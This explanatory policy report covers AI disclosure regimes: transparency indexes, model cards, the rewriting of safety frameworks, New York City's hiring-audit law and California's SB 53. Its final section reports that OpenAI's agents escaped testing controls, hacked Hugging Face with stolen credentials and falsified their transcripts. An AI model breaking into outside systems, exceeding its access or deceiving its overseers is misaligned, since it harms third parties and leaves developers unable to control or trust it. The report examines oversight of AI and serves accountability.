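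Unlike the November plan, this draft had a clear threshold, but critics thought it was far too high. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now and prevent stronger laws later. This is the displacement argument again, and it is more plausible here than against disclosure in general because the draft would override state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, partly because its ideas on pacing were so new (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic also promised revisions, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

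Sacks objects to an approval system that large companies could use against competitors, while Hashim has nearly the opposite complaint, that a bill would leave those companies too free. Both kinds of regulatory capture are possible, so Anthropic's support for a rule is not good evidence that the rule is too strict or too weak.

Sacks does accept one binding instrument, product liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they wished. He also told them to stop seeking both an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. The EU is extending product liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so a maker can owe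 damages for a harmful defect even if it was not careless.

Liability works best when the developer can pay for the damage. If a developer with $50 billion in assets caused $500 billion in damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses from it, so it would have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Approval before release is meant to prevent them.

But Sacks's fear that approval could replace liability has a precedent. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits over its safety, because Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. A year later, it allowed a patient to sue the maker of an approved drug over an inadequate warning, because Congress had passed no such bar for prescription drugs. Legislators who want both approval and liability for AI could state in the law that approval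 is no defence in court.

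## Does publishing information change what companies do?

Advocates of disclosure expect companies to behave better once outsiders can compare them, but Hartzog and colleagues expect little to change unless somebody has the power to act on the information. To test these predictions, researchers have to separate what companies publish from what they do, because a company under pressure to be open may publish more without changing its products or how it builds them. Researchers can measure publication by reading documents, but to measure conduct they need data on errors, accidents or injuries, which few studies of AI have.

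### Scoring companies on openness

The best-known measure of how much AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers launched in 2023. Foundation models are general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Each edition of the index has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it afterwards. For example, a company earns a point for publishing how much computing power the final training run used, whether the figure is large or small.

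Two researchers separately scored each of 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. They then showed each company its scores and let it correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
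| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers compiled the other six |

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that companies will publish more when someone asks. Each company released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training.

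Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know a model's risks before building a product on it. This fits the theory that disclosure works best when customers can use the information. However, Amazon, which the researchers also class as selling mainly to businesses, scored only 39. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta also finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

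Companies disclose the least about their training data. The average company earned 15% of the points for disclosing the data's size, make-up and availability. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the main figures on environmental impact. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Only three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

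Companies have reasons for this secrecy. Copyright owners are suing several of them over training data, and Google told the researchers that precise computing figures could help competitors reconstruct its methods. Developers that let anyone download their models also withhold information about their data. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* examined sixteen notable releases of this kind and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

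The average fell from 58 to 40.7, but the two figures are not directly comparable because both the indicators and the mix of companies changed. The researchers kept nine indicators, adapted 36 from earlier ones and added 55 new ones. Some requirements became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. The six reports that researchers compiled scored about half as much as the companies' own, partly because companies can disclose new information in their reports, while researchers can find only what is already public.

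Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 shows how hard these changes are to separate, because the company submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its main model was no longer one that anyone could download. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is better evidence of growing secrecy, since Meta submitted reports in both years. It published no technical report for Llama 4, the model scored in 2025, though it had published one for an earlier Llama model. On a smaller scale, OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but declined to in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

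Other companies disclosed more. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72. The six companies scored in all three editions gained about 7 points on average between 2023 and 2025, so the industry has not simply become more secretive since the index began. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. The next edition may show whether the EU's compulsory summaries of training data have changed how much companies disclose.

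Sixteen companies promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models from theft, but by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections. Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of these disclosures, but the disclosures alone don't establish that the models became harder to steal, and nobody has shown that they did.

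### What developers leave out of model cards

When developers choose what to put in a model card, they write much more about how they built the model than about where it fails. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111, about 43%, had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used software to detect which standard sections each card contained.

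| Section | Share of all cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the model cards with test results usually gave one overall figure, so readers could not check whether the model worked worse for some groups. Allowing that comparison was one of the main reasons Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards.

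There were only 639 sections on environmental impact, and model-building tools appear to have written 542 of them automatically. Developers may be more willing to disclose a figure when software produces it for them, but a tool cannot easily produce an honest account of a model's weaknesses.

These cards are now more than four years old, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar emphasis on technical details in a smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's design, test measures and computing needs, while more than 80% had nothing on interpretability.

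Liang and colleagues also tested whether fuller cards changed which models people used. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. Downloads of 16 of the models rose by 29%, with no significant change in the control group. Downloads of the other 26, which received their cards a week earlier, rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the control group.

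The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect on the 26 models. But the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the other 16 models received their cards, so it does not explain the difference well. At best, the experiment shows that some users prefer a well-documented model. The developers had not written the cards, and the researchers did not examine whether the developers later improved their models.

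### Promises that companies can rewrite

Safety frameworks should be better evidence of conduct because companies use them to promise specific actions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important and marked down vague language, so a company that "will" stop training a dangerous model scores higher than one that "may consider" stopping.

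Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company could reach 54% by copying the best-scoring provision on each criterion from its peers. Most companies had a reasonably clear procedure for deciding whether to release a model, but all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and nine scored zero on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk.

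The benchmark is demanding, and other assessors might choose different weights. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They scored only what the documents contain, so a company with good private practices would do badly if its framework was short, and a company would do well for detailed promises even if it ignored them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results.

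A company can also stay within its framework by changing the framework. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that could substantially speed up AI research, such as to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. When the company announced the next version, it said it had "sharpened" its definitions, but the new text dropped the example and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". That makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

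*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies make such changes without clearly disclosing them. Suppose a framework promises safety tests every three months and the next version promises them every six. If the company announces the new interval, readers know that the promise is weaker. If it says only that it has revised its testing schedule, they know where to look. If it doesn't mention the change, they have to compare the two documents line by line.

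Zhu collected every public version he could find of the frameworks of 12 companies and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions at seven of them. He counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what the promise covered, how strongly the company was bound, or what would happen when a model crossed a threshold. Companies published some account of eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes:

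- For 140 changes (36%), the company made clear what had changed and in which direction.
- For 134 (34%), it mentioned the general subject but left readers to find the change.
- For 118 (30%), it did not mention the change at all.

xAI published no account of the other four revisions. Across all 12, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they were included, weakened or removed commitments would make up just under half of all the changes. Companies were also less open about bad news, failing to identify 70% of weakened commitments clearly, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

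Anthropic's largest traced revision, published in February 2026, contained 86 material changes. The company explained at length why it was giving up promises to pause development on its own, but it did not clearly identify 58 of the changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. For five other revisions, Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit, a practice that Zhu found at no other company.

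Zhu used AI models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. He had two more models check a sample, and they often disagreed with him about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed with him much more often about which changes the company had not mentioned at all. Their results also showed that most changes to existing commitments weakened them, so that finding is more secure than the exact percentages.

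Publication let an outsider detect that companies had weakened their promises, but it did not stop them from doing so. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a promise. This would make revisions easier to follow but would not prevent them, and an outsider would still need access to the company to learn whether its staff had changed what they do.

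### The restaurant grades reconsidered

Because there is little evidence on AI, results from other industries matter more, especially those from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles. The grades' reputation rests heavily on a 2003 study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, who found that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the data and concluded that the finding does not hold up.

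One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state in the years before restaurant grades began in Los Angeles in 1998. Illness then fell sharply as the outbreak ended. Ho and colleagues found the same drop in nearby counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants, so something other than the Los Angeles grades was probably responsible.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result, still finding a fall in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. The fall was not statistically significant when they compared the county only with the rest of Southern California, which is the most important comparison because those counties shared the outbreak. Ho and colleagues add that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, so even a better study of this period could miss a large benefit. The grades may have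 prevented illness, but the best-known evidence for this is now weak.

A later project in San Francisco, described in *Digitizing Disclosure*, provides better evidence that disclosure can affect restaurants. Researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores where people were already choosing a restaurant. Interest in buying from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. When Yelp added a prominent warning to the pages of the worst performers, interest fell by a further 9%, and those restaurants became less likely to receive another warning. Their kitchens probably became cleaner, although the project did not measure illness.

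A restaurant can also get a better hygiene grade without becoming cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project reports that inspectors in San Diego gave increasingly generous grades and that inspectors in New York scored restaurants inconsistently.

### When disclosure works

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that compulsory disclosure usually fails. They point out that people receive far more disclosures than they could read, and that many would rather have advice from someone they trust. Lawmakers keep adding disclosure requirements because they cost the government little and provoke less opposition than a ban.

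This criticism applies well to a system card of more than a hundred pages. It is less convincing when the intended readers are specialists, such as the regulators who used the American data on toxic pollution.

The San Francisco warnings had advantages that most AI disclosures lack. City inspectors scored all restaurants by the same rules, and a bad score put customers off. AI developers mostly choose and run their own tests. In the 2025 index, only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Business customers can often switch to another model, but a job applicant cannot choose which software an employer uses to screen her.

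A study of face-analysis software suggests that publishing information can lead companies to improve their products when more of these conditions are met. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the same photographs of members of parliament. The software classified each person's gender, and the highest error rate for darker-skinned women was almost 35%. In a follow-up study in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for this group that were 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

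This result comes much closer to showing that companies changed their conduct than a transparency score does, because the researchers tested the products directly. It is still not conclusive. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos this way before, so they may also have been improving, and the named companies may have tuned their software to a test they knew about. The researchers did not need the companies' permission, since anyone could send photographs to these products and check the answers. Outsiders cannot do that with a bank's private loan model or an unreleased frontier model.

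## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Job applicants cannot test the private software that employers use to screen them, so New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to have an independent auditor compare how the software treats people of different races and sexes, and to post the results on their websites. When enforcement began in July 2023, no other government required bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law sets no limit on the differences an audit may find, which makes it a useful test of what publication alone can achieve, though some of its failures stem from the city's weak enforcement.

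### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, category, ranking or recommendation. Most employers lease their tools from software firms, but the law places all the duties on the employer.

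The law covers a tool only if it has enough influence on the decision. Under a 2023 rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Two employers can therefore use the same program and have different duties. Suppose one gives the program's score 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and a written test 20%. The law covers that employer. A second employer gives the score and the interview 40% each and the test 20%. The score does not outweigh every other factor, so the law probably does not apply. Applicants cannot see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it.

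The rule also defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. The law therefore doesn't cover software that searches online profiles for people to invite to apply, even though the people it passes over may never hear about the job.

### What the auditor calculates

The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the software firm. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

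| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 20 ÷ 20 = 1.00 |
| B | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 |
| C | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for each sex, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. The law does not require testing for bias against older or disabled applicants.

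An employer with these figures must post the ratio of 0.60. Local Law 144 does not stop it from using the tool after that, because the law sets no minimum ratio. Group C's selection rate would have to reach 16% to meet the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb that the law does not adopt. The department's rule includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 in that example, and the rule does not require the employer to respond.

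Other discrimination law still applies, and Local Law 144 preserves applicants' right to sue and the powers of the city's human rights commission. A rejected applicant from group C could cite the posted ratio as evidence, which gives the employer a reason not to post it.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This method can miss a large gap. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them come from the first group, the interview rates are 18% and 2%, a ratio of 0.11. An audit of the scores alone would still report 1.00.

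*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that, beyond these formulas, the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, provided the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The pooled ratio may look good even if the tool works badly for that employer's applicants.

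### What applicants learn

An employer must post the date of the latest audit and the source of the data. For each group, it must also post the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. The audit must be no more than a year old while the tool is in use, and the employer must keep this summary online for six months after last using the tool.

Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must list the qualities the tool will assess. Employers can put it in the job advertisement or on their website instead of writing to each person. They must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but they do not have to offer one, so an applicant who objects to the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

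The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for a year could cost up to $500 + (364 × $1,500) = $546,500. Missing notices are separate violations that could add to this total.

### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find any of this information in *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, and the employers' pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers chose most of the employers from those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results apply better to professional jobs than to shop or warehouse work. They checked everything the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students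 had missed.

The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, including 14 audits and 12 notices from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City. These documents were hard to find, and students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice or 19 for an audit.

These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law by failing to post an audit. An employer might have no such tool, or might have decided that its tool had too little influence on hiring for the law to apply. It might also have ignored the law, or paid for an audit and hidden the result. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, because the website shows no audit in any of them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because investigators can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Missing notices are even weaker evidence of a violation,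 since an employer can email them after someone applies, and the students did not submit applications.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used hiring algorithms elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law changed that company's conduct, but nobody knows whether its New York applicants were treated more fairly as a result.

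Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but that is the most plausible explanation for why the posted ratios were better than the auditors' accounts suggest. Employers may have a financial reason to withhold them, because the fine for not posting an audit may be much smaller than the cost of a discrimination case based on a posted ratio.

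### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, describe the method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff interviewed city officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and repeated the department's review of 32 companies.

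The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls to the hotline never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, a city operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Because the hotline was so unreliable, the very small number of complaints the department had received was weak evidence that employers were complying.

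The department found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Some concerned the quality of the audits or the data behind them, and others concerned the independence of the auditors or how companies had posted the results. The department had rarely consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. Companies that used a tool but published nothing may be the larger problem, but neither review could find them because the department had taken the 32 names from lists of companies that had published audits.

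The department's commissioner had acknowledged some of these difficulties to the City Council six months earlier. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she said the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described the department's approach as "education-first".

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly and to check audits more thoroughly. However, it declined to study why so few people complained, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

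### What changed in 2026

The department became much more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before an October hearing on AI.

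Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), written in April, describes the department's first cases under Levine. They concerned delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies, and none was brought under Local Law 144. One agency had to pay more than $2.2 million, so the department can impose serious penalties when it pursues a case. The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees and leaves Local Law 144 unchanged.

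*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes different approaches in other states. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. An employer there with group C's figures would have to worry about the gap itself, whether or not it published them. Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants and employees about these tools from October 2027. It will not require bias audits, though courts may consider an employer's own testing when they hear discrimination claims.

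### What better enforcement could fix

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it was a necessary first step. It created a market for auditors, gave them a reason to develop their methods, and put information about some hiring tools on the public record. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, used published audits to build software for their own audit firm and to advise other cities on writing similar laws. But the law has produced poor evidence to guide later ones, because so many audits may be missing that researchers cannot tell whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or had no effect.

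The lost calls and superficial reviews were failures of enforcement, and the city could correct them without amending the law. It could probably also look for violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the department had the power to do this, though Wright and colleagues thought the law did not grant it. The department needs no special power to read a company's website, and WilmerHale notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. An inspector could ask an employer for its audits and records of how managers use the scores, which would settle many of the cases that the Cornell students could not.

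Relying on complaints to enforce the law was a particularly bad choice because of how the law was designed. An applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that software rejected her, so the worst violations are among the least likely to produce a complaint, even with a better hotline.

The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that the law "has no teeth" (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Stronger enforcement, such as larger fines, cannot fix the law's narrow scope, because an employer could still escape its duties by giving a tool's score slightly less weight. The city could prevent this by covering every tool that ranks or rejects applicants, but this would also require audits of some tools that make little difference.

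The law was also designed without a pass mark, so even with perfect enforcement, an employer would only have to publish the 0.60 result on its website and could keep using the tool. If the city added a pass mark, employers with bad results would have even more reason to hide them, so the city would also need auditors to send every result directly to the department.

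## California's frontier AI law and the OpenAI incidents of 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In New York City, by contrast, an employer can publish a bad audit and change nothing. SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in November California sued OpenAI under two much older laws.

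### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to developers of frontier models, which, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost four months to do that much work. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

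Most of those duties concern catastrophic risk. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* gives the definition as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm counts only if the model causes it in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime or escaping its developer's control. A biased hiring program or many small frauds would not meet this definition.

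The main duty, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it uses recognised standards, how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what precautions it then takes. The framework must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including that a model gets around its oversight.

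Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Most of the required information is easy to provide, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, large developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

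Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
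- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The public can also report incidents to the office, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, but cannot obtain the reports that developers file. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the office must start publishing annual anonymised summaries by January 2027. Officials may share individual reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security.

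Employees can reveal information that a company would prefer to keep quiet. Developers may not punish staff who manage these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and keep them informed of what happens next.

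The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, depending on severity. Counsel Stack's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) lists the grounds: failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids, or failing to follow the company's own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

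### The company writes the rules it must obey

SB 53 imposes a duty on developers and a penalty for violating it, but lets each company decide how safe its models have to be. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, the bill asks developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but "does not prescribe any particular standards."

This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, whereas companies could previously ignore their own frameworks. But it also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to stop training any model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in testing, while another's commits it only to "consider additional safeguards". If both continue training after such a result, the first developer has broken the law, but the second probably has not.

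A developer can also change its framework without convincing the state that the change is justified. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which would make it harder to drop a promise unnoticed.

New York and Illinois have followed California's general approach. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described New York's RAISE Act as similar to SB 53 before the governor signed it. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

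| Law | Position | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days; penalties up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with duties from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; penalties up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 | Annual audits of frontier developers |

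The Illinois audits are the biggest departure from California's law, which relies on the company's own account unless an employee or a member of the public comes forward or the attorney general investigates.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet the new law. The company committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers and take the precautions set for that tier.

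OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), none of the system cards gave a tier for any of the four dangers. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but that they then have to follow them.

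OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had tested the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

That reply is stronger for cyberattacks, where OpenAI published a rating on a different scale, than for loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control at all. If OpenAI assigned the missing tiers privately, it followed part of its framework, and the dispute is about what it had to publish. If it never assigned them, it may have broken the promise itself. Outsiders cannot tell which happened from the system cards alone.

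The possible penalty is also uncertain. If a court found a violation, the maximum would be $3 million if it counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted each of the four missing tiers separately.

Still, this is the best evidence so far that SB 53 can work as its supporters intended. A small organisation compared two sets of public documents and found a specific promise that OpenAI appeared to have broken. Before 2026, the same comparison could have embarrassed OpenAI, but the attorney general could not have sought a penalty under SB 53.

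### An attack outside the reporting rules

The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days and took place between the second and third of those releases or shortly before them, while OpenAI was testing experimental models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

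SB 53 did not require that announcement. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

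The category for deceptive models is a closer fit. METR found that some of the agents' transcripts contained falsified passages. But a regulator would also have to show that this deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

Even a broader definition would have done little to help Hugging Face, because the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI learned of its agents' role from Hugging Face about a week after the breach, so a report filed about three weeks after it could still have been on time.

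In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover agents that disrupted a public website without reaching confidential data.

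### What California's lawsuit relies on

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public bodies act against a public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, likewise describes one claim of public nuisance and one of unfair competition.

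SB 53 could still support the state's case. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state pursue a company for breaking another law, and in principle that law could be SB 53. The state's opening argument is instead that OpenAI misled people.

This argument depends on what OpenAI had published. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in secure environments that could contain them. The state says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI removed protections from models during testing, failed to follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped.

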